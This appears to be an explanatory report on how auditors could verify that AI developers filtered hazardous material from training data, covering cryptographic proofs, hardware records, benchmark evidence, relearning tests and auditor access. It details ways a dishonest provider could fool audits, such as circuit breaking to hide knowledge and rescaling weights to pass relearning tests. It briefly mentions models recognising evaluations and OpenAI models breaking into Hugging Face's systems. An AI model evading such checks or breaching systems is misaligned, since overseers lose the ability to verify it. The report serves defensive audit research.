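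With such a proof, an auditor would still need to trust the cryptography and the software, but not the provider or a chip maker. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps in earlier proof systems that a cheating provider could exploit by making numbers wrap around. In a decision tree, this could reverse a comparison and let the provider pass off as correctly trained a tree that the training procedure would not have produced.

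In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the provider proves how well the model scores on it. Despite its name, the method does not prove how the provider trained the model, so it needs much less computation. The amount does not depend on the length of training. The proof could help an auditor test the effect claim for a secret model, but it does not cover the training corpus, so it cannot establish which documents the model learned from.

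### Proving only random steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only randomly chosen parts of a pre-training run. The provider first commits to the corpus, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, its computers hash intermediate results at every step, and separate devices hash the data passing between machines. Without these devices, a provider could fabricate a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

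The auditor later chooses a step and a random sample of the numbers calculated in it, and the provider proves that those numbers follow from the committed data and weights. If 1% of the numbers in a calculation were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing every error. The provider could also commit in advance to a limit on the share of the corpus that a public classifier flags, then use a sample of documents to prove that the corpus stays within it.

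Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would cost $2–10 million for a $100 million training run. In June 2026, they thought a usable prototype was about three years away and listed thirteen unsolved problems. They consider proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, the riskiest part of the project. They say nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a network with a million parameters. This overlooks Kaizen, but Kaizen converts the network to whole-number arithmetic, while their design has to prove the floating-point calculations the GPUs actually performed.

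The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, or training across several data centres. The network devices cannot monitor data that moves between GPUs inside the same machine.

### Connecting a model to an approved dataset

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to connect a model to an approved dataset without proving any training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a summary of the dataset that includes its Merkle root. The provider fine-tunes a model on the data and calculates ΔW, the change in the weights of each layer. It then derives a list of random-looking numbers, v, from the secret values behind its commitments to the summary and signature, and calculates an inner product for each layer:

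B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩

When the model answers a user, the provider proves that the authority's signature is genuine, that ΔW is the difference between the old and new weights, and that it calculated B correctly. The provider also includes the question and answer in a hash, so that nobody can reuse the proof for another conversation.

None of this shows how the provider obtained ΔW. A provider with the signed summary could fine-tune on entirely different data, calculate B from the resulting weights and pass every check. Namazi and colleagues say a valid proof implies that the approved data influenced the model. But their formal definition of a successful attack covers only proofs based on a summary that the authority never signed, so the security theorem does not rule out this substitution.

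ZKPROV proves that the provider has the signed summary of an approved dataset and has committed to a particular change in the weights. The auditor has to trust that the authority approved the right data and that the provider trained on it. The proof could be a useful record if the provider is careful, but if the provider is dishonest, it adds little to the claim that the model was trained on that data beyond a commitment to the weights.

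Namazi and colleagues tested ZKPROV with an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. They report proving times of 0.8–1.5 seconds on a laptop in one set of results and about 122 seconds in another. They suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen, which would fill the gap but bring back the computation needed to prove each step.

### Hardware records of training

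A provider could also run the training program in isolated hardware. The program would accept only documents that match the Merkle root of the filtered corpus. When training finished, the hardware would sign a statement linking that root to a hash of the final weights. If isolation slows training as little as Trask and colleagues report for isolated GPUs in general, this method would add far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof.

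As with filtering, the auditor has to trust the hardware and check the program, this time to confirm that it has no other way to load data. The hardware is harder to secure in pre-training because thousands of GPUs may exchange updates at every step. A single machine outside the isolated system could send updates calculated from undisclosed documents, so every machine would need to verify the others.

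Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe other proposals, including chips that monitor a GPU's memory and network cards with added verification chips. They object that a few companies control the designs, so rival governments might not accept the records. They also estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. This estimate may be somewhat pessimistic because they are arguing for their own alternative, and it doesn't apply to the isolated GPUs that already exist.

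An auditor could learn very little about the training data from a network record alone. It contains hashes of the messages between machines, and a message calculated from a virology paper looks like any other. The record becomes useful when the provider must re-run a training step, or prove that the step was computed correctly, with a result that matches the recorded hashes.

### Why "nothing else was used" is harder to prove

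To show that a model was trained only on the filtered corpus, a provider needs evidence about the starting weights, every training step and every change the provider made to the model afterwards. Evidence about one step is enough to show that the model was trained on a particular document. The provider could prove that the document was in that step's batch and that the weights changed accordingly.

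Checking random training steps can limit the amount of undisclosed training but can't rule it out. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, and the provider uses undisclosed text in ten of them, which could hold up to 40 million tokens, or about 20,000 documents. An auditor who checks 1,000 random steps perfectly has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A provider adding only 250 documents could put them all in one step, which would lower the chance to 1%.

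If all 1,000 checks succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the steps were false. But 0.3% is 300 steps, which could contain 1.2 billion tokens. An auditor who wants to rule out even one false step has to verify every step, through a full proof, a complete re-run or a hardware record that covers the whole run.

### Starting from existing weights

Even a proof of every training step is misleading if the starting weights already contain the prohibited knowledge. A provider could train a model on unfiltered text, commit to the resulting weights as the starting point, and then train honestly on the filtered corpus. Each step would be correct, and the training data would match the committed corpus.

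The seed used by Choi and colleagues is a good defence because the auditor can recompute the random starting weights and compare them with the first checkpoint. A provider might try many seeds to find starting weights that lead to a particular finished model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impractical number of attempts, because large networks can end training with a great many different sets of weights. They acknowledge that the argument fails for some simple models and depends on assumptions they have not proved.

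A company that builds on someone else's model, which is a common way to save money, cannot use this defence. It can prove its own fine-tuning steps but would need the original developer's records to prove the pre-training. VeriLoRA's proofs have the same limitation because they take the original model as given.

### Synthetic text and later training

Knowledge from unfiltered data can also enter a model through synthetic text. Suppose a provider trains one model on the unfiltered corpus and has it write a million articles for a second model's training corpus. The provider runs the filter on these articles and proves that the second model trained only on text that passed. All the proofs could be valid even if the first model had explained a hazardous method in everyday language that the filter missed.

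The articles could also pass on traits through subliminal learning. However, the experiments on it mostly transferred simple preferences, so they are weak evidence that a model could pass on a laboratory method this way.

The auditor could require the provider to label synthetic text and identify the model that wrote it. Ruling out unfiltered sources completely would also require a proof of training for that model. That model may have been trained on synthetic text too, so the auditor might need proofs for several earlier models. If another company made one of them, the provider probably can't supply its proof.

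Training usually continues after the main corpus, so the evidence must cover the later stages too. Choi and colleagues' method can handle a series of fixed datasets, such as a main corpus followed by annealing data, by computing a new seed for each. It does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. That training data does not exist in advance, so the provider cannot hash it to compute the seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning for later work. If another model scores the answers, its scores could reflect knowledge from its own unfiltered training data, even though none of that data appears in the provider's corpus.

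The provider could also complete this training honestly and then offer customers a different model. An auditor with access to the deployed weights can compare their hash with the final one in the training record. If the model is available only through an online service, the provider would have to prove that the model's answers came from the committed weights. Anthropic's FlashProve is designed for this kind of proof, but the auditor would still need a separate record of how the provider trained those weights.

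## What the finished model reveals about the filter

A model's score on a prohibited subject depends not only on the filter but also on the quality of the test, what the permitted text taught the model, and what the provider did after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues inferred from their finished models' poor biology scores that the filter had caught enough. Because of these other factors, that inference can be wrong, and so can the inference that a model which knows a prohibited subject had a bad filter.

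### Low scores

A model can score well on a weak test with little knowledge of the subject. Each question in WMDP-Bio has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They made two stricter versions. One keeps 868 questions, after dropping those that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing the choices together.

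They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, using different data filters or none. The general score in the table is the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list on both corpora ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
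| Word list on main corpus, both stages on annealing data ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages on both corpora | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filters removed only 42–50% of the score above chance on the multiple-choice questions, but at least 84% when the answers were scored separately. An auditor could judge the same filter mediocre or excellent depending on the test format.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, and the filtered models' biology scores often rose. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the models had probably become familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

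The scores are also a coarse measure of the filter's accuracy. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the annealing data as the weak one, but the two models' biology scores differ by less than three percentage points. An auditor could not calculate either filter's recall from these results.

The experiment is convincing because it compares the filtered models with an unfiltered one. The filtered models did about as well on general tests as the unfiltered one, so they had not learned less of everything. An outside auditor usually has only the filtered model and so can't make this comparison.

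In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. Filtering had a small effect on accuracy on WMDP questions, which fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because accuracy above the 25% chance level fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

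An auditor who saw only the 30.8% score could not tell whether the filter had lowered it. Even an auditor with both models might miss the difference, because chance typically shifts a score of this size by about 1.3 points in a single run through the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents poorly predicted its effect on the model. Of the six methods they tried on synthetic documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second step after the small model. The weapons score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real training documents may differ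 from the synthetic ones. An auditor's own test documents could differ from the training data in the same way.

### Hidden knowledge

A provider can also train a model on prohibited text and then teach it not to show what it learned. The simplest way is to train it to refuse certain questions, and a refusal gives no information about what the model knows. Circuit breaking, a more thorough method, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

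O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model and compared it with the filtered ones. The two approaches worked about equally well on ordinary tests, though circuit breaking suppressed multiple-choice scores slightly more and filtering did slightly better when the answers were scored separately. An auditor who only asked questions could easily have mistaken the unfiltered model with circuit breaking for a filtered one.

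O'Brien and colleagues further trained filtered models and a model with circuit breaking on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological weapons. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is a useful way to tell the two kinds of model apart because the auditor needs no hazardous material, but it requires the weights or permission to train the model. The test would also miss any suppression that survives such training.

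### Abilities that survive a working filter

A model may answer a prohibited question because someone has just given it the answer. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the biology papers they wanted to exclude. Their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no defence withstood an attacker who first trained the model on the papers and then also supplied the text. An auditor should therefore switch off any search tool before testing what a model learned from its corpus.

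Filtering also seems to work better against specific facts than against general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that variants of these models did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. A model doesn't need any particular fact to insult someone or agree to a harmful request, so doing either is weak evidence that a filter missed documents.

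Permitted data can also teach part of a prohibited skill. The best evidence comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn to predict words. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a public protein database, with and without its viral proteins. Their strictest filter also removed proteins closely related to viral ones, removing 4.8% of entries in total.

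Removing viral proteins from the training data weakened the model mainly on viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

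However, the effect varied between viruses. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. An auditor who tested only influenza might have concluded that the provider had left influenza proteins in the data, even though the filter had removed them all. In a separate test of filling in missing amino acids, filtering reduced performance most on the virus families that the unfiltered model had learned best. The correlation for influenza may therefore have fallen so little only because the unfiltered model had learned little about that family.

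Maiwald and colleagues then trained the most strictly filtered model further, using only laboratory results for non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The model must have applied what it learned from permitted data to the viral proteins. An auditor who tested it afterwards could have mistaken this improvement for a leak in the filter.

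Genome models present the same problem. The developers of the Evo models left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi, among others). According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), these models are initially poor at predicting the effects of mutations in such viruses. Scale AI, which took part in that research, warns that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Such knowledge could remain because the filter missed some viral sequences, or because the model learned general patterns from permitted genomes that also apply to viruses. There is no unfiltered model for comparison, so, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without its filter.

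An auditor might ask a provider to train a small pair of models, with and without the filter, which would take less compute than a full-size comparison but could miss the filter's effect. In the protein mutation test, filtering caused a statistically significant drop only at 650 million parameters and above, so a smaller pair could have made the filter appear to do nothing.

### How quickly a model relearns

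An auditor who can train the model could also measure how quickly it learns the prohibited material. In principle, a model should learn it faster if the knowledge was only suppressed than if it was never there. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the 24,453 excluded papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added after pre-training. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps were usually enough to undo those safeguards.

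This resistance is cheap to overcome in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run costs about $50 in computing. They also retrained their own filtered models on the removed viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones at filling in missing amino acids. At their prices, this cost about $1 for the 150-million-parameter model, $14–15 for the 650-million-parameter model and $47–79 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

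These figures exclude the cost of finding the data. Most viral protein sequences are public, so an attacker would need little more than the computing time. Hazardous text may be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. A filter may therefore offer useful protection while the removed documents are hard to find, even if a model could learn them in a few hours.

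Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make a more basic objection. They ask whether removing information can guarantee that a model will relearn slowly. Their measure is mutual information, which they apply to the harmful data D and the model's weights Θ:

I(D; Θ) = H(D) − H(D | Θ)

H(D) is the uncertainty about which harmful documents the data contained, and H(D | Θ) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the weights. If a filter removes every harmful document, those documents cannot affect the weights, so the mutual information, H(D) − H(D | Θ), is zero. Rosati and colleagues stress that the model may still contain useful information about the subject from safe documents.

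A stricter condition is that the model's internal representation contains no information about the correct answers. A model that meets this condition may still learn them very quickly. Suppose the correct answer Y always equals the input X, which is either +1 or −1, and the model's answer is aX. If a = 0, the model always answers 0, which gives no information about Y. Its loss on every example is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly. So mutual information alone cannot guarantee that relearning will take more than one step.

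Two models that give the same answers can also learn at different speeds if their weights are scaled differently. A language model uses the products of "query" and "key" weights to compute how much attention to give each earlier word. Multiplying every query weight by α and dividing every key weight by α leaves these products and all the model's answers unchanged, but it changes how the model trains. With α = 8, plain gradient descent initially has 1/64 of its usual effect through the query weights and 64 times its usual effect through the key weights.

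Rosati and colleagues tried this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from Deep Ignorance. They trained each model for 293 steps on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on the other 100. The table shows averages over three runs, except the number of steps, which is the median.

| Model | α | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, other questions |
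|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as quickly as the unchanged unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it learn them more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is "simply" an artefact of how the weights are represented.

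That goes further than the experiment supports. O'Brien and colleagues trained on research papers for about 10,000 steps, but this test used a few hundred steps on quiz questions, which may mostly teach a model how to take the quiz. The unchanged filtered model finished at 45.3% on the other questions, about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer. With only 100 such questions, chance could also explain a difference of several points. Rosati and colleagues argue that a guarantee must hold for the version of a model that learns fastest, but they did not report whether the unfiltered model would also learn faster with α = 8.

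Much of the original claim survives. Rescaling does not change a model's answers, so the filtered models still had less biology knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues released them. They also still resisted the attacks that the team tried. But those results do not guarantee resistance to stronger attacks, which O'Brien and colleagues had warned might extract more from their models. Rosati and colleagues say that their result limits certification but does not show that filtering is useless.

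The most worrying result for an auditor is that an unfiltered model can be made to relearn slowly. A dishonest provider could skip the filter, rescale the weights in a single pass and do well on a simple relearning test. The auditor can make this trick harder by trying several scalings and learning rates and reporting the fastest recovery.

The order of the training data can also disguise what a model learned. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with a single weight, which one harmful example sets to either +0.1 or −0.1, depending on its content. If each harmless example then shrinks the weight by 10%, 100 of them reduce its size to about 0.000003. The model's answers look blank, but the sign of the weight still reveals the harmful example. In experiments with a small language model, relearning also tended to take longer when the target text had come earlier in training.

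Fast relearning does not prove earlier exposure either. Rosati and colleagues taught a very small model to recognise certain categories of news article and then removed the ability. The model needed about 252 steps to relearn them, while a version that had never received this training needed about 75. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the untrained version was also much worse at other categories, but an auditor who judged by speed alone would have wrongly concluded that the untrained version was the one with earlier exposure.

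### Kimi K3.1 Pro

One real case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026 with weights that anyone can download. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, while keeping general coding skills. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

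*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

If these figures are right, the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot's comparison with an uncut version is more informative than anything most companies publish, but only Moonshot can repeat it.

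An outsider still can't calculate the filter's recall from these scores, because several explanations fit a fall from 90.5% to 81%. The filter may have missed most documents about cyberattacks, or it may have caught nearly all of them while the model worked out how to exploit flaws from its general knowledge of code. The change to the reinforcement-learning environments may even have caused the whole drop, in which case removing documents had no effect on the score.

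It is also unclear whether the cuts affected pre-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model shares K3's base and differs mainly in later training. If so, Moonshot may have filtered only the material it added to an existing model, and the scores would reveal little about any filter used in K3's pre-training.

K3's low score is not evidence of a good filter either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation, based on an American official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. Anthropic's safeguards could then explain why K3 was weak at hacking.

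Outside testing has since confirmed that the released model is good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Kimi was the first model with downloadable weights to reach that level. But the institute compared it with another company's model, so the result doesn't show how much the cuts changed its hacking ability.

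To learn more about the filter, an auditor would need to test the uncut version. Versions in which Moonshot had changed only the corpus or only the reinforcement-learning environments would be even better.

### Testing for particular documents

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. This checks whether a filter missed something more directly than testing what the model knows. Like the memorisation check on training transcripts, it relies on the tendency of models to predict text better after training on it.

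Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, describe two common measures. Perplexity summarises how badly the model predicts a text of L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

Lower perplexity is evidence that the model trained on the text. The other measure, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities.

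However, a model may also predict a text well because the text is simple, famous or similar to many others. A document may appear only once in pre-training, among hundreds of millions of others, which leaves a faint trace. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested several methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a large public corpus called the Pile. In most settings, the methods barely beat random guessing. Some apparent successes elsewhere came from comparing older texts used in training with newer texts that were not, so the methods may have been detecting the age of the text.

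Even a somewhat better test would produce mostly false alarms in a filter audit. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 prohibited documents, of which 100 got through the filter. If a test flags 5% of the documents used in training and 1% of the others, it will flag about five documents that the filter missed and 99 that it correctly removed.

Niu and colleagues try to get more out of such weak evidence by testing whole collections. They split each document into chunks, calculate several measures for each chunk, and combine these into a chunk score using a formula fitted on documents whose status the auditor already knows. They then combine the chunk scores into a document score so that one revealing passage is not lost among many ordinary ones.

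The auditor compares these document scores with those of similar documents known to be absent from the training data. The auditor can test whether the two sets of scores differ overall, which could reveal that a company used a publisher's journals even if no single article provides convincing evidence. Another procedure lists the documents with the strongest evidence of having been in the training data and limits the expected share listed by mistake.

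Testing a collection is most useful when the model trained on much of it. Suppose training on a document raises its score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the auditor compares the average scores of 10,000 prohibited documents and 10,000 documents absent from the training data. Chance would typically shift the difference between the averages by about 0.014 standard deviations. If the provider never ran the filter, the expected difference is 0.1, which is easy to detect. If the filter removed 99% of the prohibited documents, the expected difference is only 0.001. The test might therefore expose a provider that skipped the filter, but it would not distinguish 99% recall from 100%.

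Identifying the individual documents that got through is harder still. Suppose an auditor wants to flag 100 of 10,000 documents, with at most 10% of those wrongly flagged. The standard procedure requires each flagged document to score higher than about 99.9% of documents absent from the training data. To measure that threshold, the auditor would need around 1,000 documents known to be absent.

Those documents must also resemble the prohibited ones in every relevant way except that the model didn't train on them. Niu and colleagues prove that their error limits hold under this kind of condition and calculate how departures from it add to the errors. Their examples show how hard the condition is to meet. For scientific papers, they could use the Pile's official split between training and test data. For books, they treated 105 classics published by 2021 as probable training data and 60 books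 from 2023 as absent. Many people had probably quoted and discussed the classics online, so a model might predict them better than the newer books even if it hadn't trained on either.

This is harder in a filter audit. The auditor can't simply use the documents the provider claims to have removed, because the audit is supposed to find out whether they are absent. The auditor also needs the model's probability for each token, which some commercial services don't provide, and copies of the prohibited texts, which may be dangerous or illegal to hold.

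A laboratory could set up a fair comparison before the provider collects its data. It could write several thousand documents that are harmless but covered by the filter's rule, publish a randomly chosen half on ordinary websites and keep the rest private. Because the split was random, a clear difference in scores between the two halves would be strong evidence that published documents had reached the model. The laboratory would also need to do the same with documents that the filter should keep, to check that the test could detect such a difference.

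## How much of the data an auditor should be allowed to see

Auditors can't settle most questions about a filter by testing the finished model, and they can use proofs and remote queries only for questions that someone thought to ask. They would learn more by reading some of the documents, but providers have good reasons to refuse. Some researchers think proofs and remote queries can replace disclosure. Others want auditors to read raw samples under supervision. Still others argue that data reveals so little about a model that auditors should test the model instead.

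The law doesn't settle how much of the data an auditor should be allowed to see. The EU AI Office's powers focus on access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

### The case for testing the model

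In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue in detail for starting with the model. They compare four kinds of access a company could give an auditor.

| Access to | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the data came from, how well the company cleaned it, which groups are missing | How the model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the company trained the model to do well | How the model behaves with this data and these starting weights |
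| Model "skeleton" (the design without the weights) | What goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect | How the model behaves once trained |
| Trained model | How this model responds to any query | The company's reasons, intentions and care |

Cen and Alur's main argument is that the same training data can produce many different models. Two companies could train on identical text and get models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness because they chose different designs or settings. An auditor who had read every document still wouldn't know how either model behaves. They conclude that every auditor should at least have black-box access, which means being able to send the model queries and see its answers. Black-box tests reveal little about the company's technology, work on models of any design and can cover situations that haven't arisen yet.

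Cen and Alur think auditors sometimes need more than queries. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave "reactions" five times as much weight as "likes", which spread emotional posts more widely. The public learned of the resulting problems from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting.

They are sceptical of strict requirements for training data because "most bright-line rules are easily circumvented". For example, a rule might allow one prohibited document in every 100,000. A corpus of 410 million documents could then contain 4,100 of them. The provider could obey the rule but train the model on each of these a hundred times as often as on the other documents. Counting repeats, about 0.1% of the documents used in training would then be prohibited, a hundred times the limit. An auditor who had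 the whole corpus but no training records would see nothing wrong.

One corpus can produce many models, which is a good reason not to judge a model by its data, but a weaker reason to ignore the data when auditing a filter. The accuracy claim is about the corpus, regardless of how the model behaves. Rules against collecting abuse images or private medical records also protect the people in them, even if the model learns nothing from the files. Different corpora can produce models that give similar answers. In Deep Ignorance, for example, an unfiltered model with circuit breaking did about as well on ordinary tests as the filtered ones. Cen and Alur themselves support audits of how companies acquire and clean data because they expect these audits to encourage better practice.

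Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model just before release is insufficient: serious harm can occur earlier, while the company is using the model internally; many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model; and a model may recognise that someone is testing it. The point about procedures applies to filters, since a good score for one model doesn't show that the provider will filter its next crawl properly.

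### Trading access for queries and computing power

Cen returned to the question of access in November 2026, when Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They use "data" to mean queries to the model and its responses, and they leave access to training data for future work.

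Small neural networks, called probes, were trained to do the auditor's job. The probes differed in access, queries and size, and each combination was run 64 times. If two combinations produced equally good audits, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for the first task, in which the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04–0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02–0.10. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01–0.03.

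In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The probe was used to detect these substitutions, and its score could range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. With only the model's final prediction, it scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the raw number behind the prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

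The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24–72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added at most 0.01 each. But on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, probes with full access and the most transcripts averaged only 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on.

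These figures can't be used to set the number of documents an auditor of a filter should read. The first two tasks used tiny artificial classifiers, and the paper's charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so the probes look somewhat better than a typical one would. But the results are a good reason not to set the same level of access for every audit. A residual rate is an average, like the gap between groups, so an auditor may gain more from additional labelled documents than from deeper access to each one. That works only if the answers are honest. When the provider might be lying, a bare percentage from a hidden corpus is much like the bare prediction in the second task.

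### Remote queries in place of disclosure

Beers and Toner (2025) think that outsiders can often get their answers without seeing the data, as they explain in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They accept that companies have legitimate worries about privacy, security and intellectual property. They add that existing ways of granting access are hard to use routinely because they usually require long legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on what outsiders can ask.

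Beers and Toner's main example of querying hidden data is a trial at the video platform Dailymotion, which used OpenMined's software. Outside researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. With the company's approval, they ran code that compared each video's suggestiveness score with how much the algorithm recommended it. They found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, neither side needed an extensive legal review. Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access.

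This method suits questions about numbers that already exist. A filter audit has no reliable danger score for each document, because the only available score may be the filter's own. A language model could classify the documents remotely, but it might make the same mistakes as the filter. A cryptographic proof cannot establish whether a document is dangerous.

Beers and Toner acknowledge that owners could veto any question in the trials. They want legislation as a backstop, such as a proposed American law that would require social media companies to share internal information with approved researchers. The public may learn little even from a completed evaluation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind's evaluation with hidden test prompts led to a published method but no published score for the model.

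### Reading rooms and embedded assessors

Lawyers have already read confidential training data under supervision. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed on terms for inspecting its datasets at its San Francisco office. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and use a computer with no network connection. They could take notes but not copy training data into them. Futurism adds that visitors couldn't bring in electronic devices and that OpenAI had never before let outsiders see its training data. A federal magistrate judge adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

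The two sides then argued over how much OpenAI had to provide. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that OpenAI offered only the documents of at least 20,000 words from one GPT-4 dataset, but in January 2025 the court ordered it to produce the whole dataset under a sealed security protocol. A 20,000-word minimum would ruin a filter audit, because it would exclude nearly every forum post and web page. In a case against Meta, by contrast, a judge decided that producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size. A random sample would largely avoid that objection. But the authors' lawyers were looking for particular books and had a court to enforce their request, whereas an auditor may have only a contract.

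In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025), Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year later, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to test how the company monitors its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

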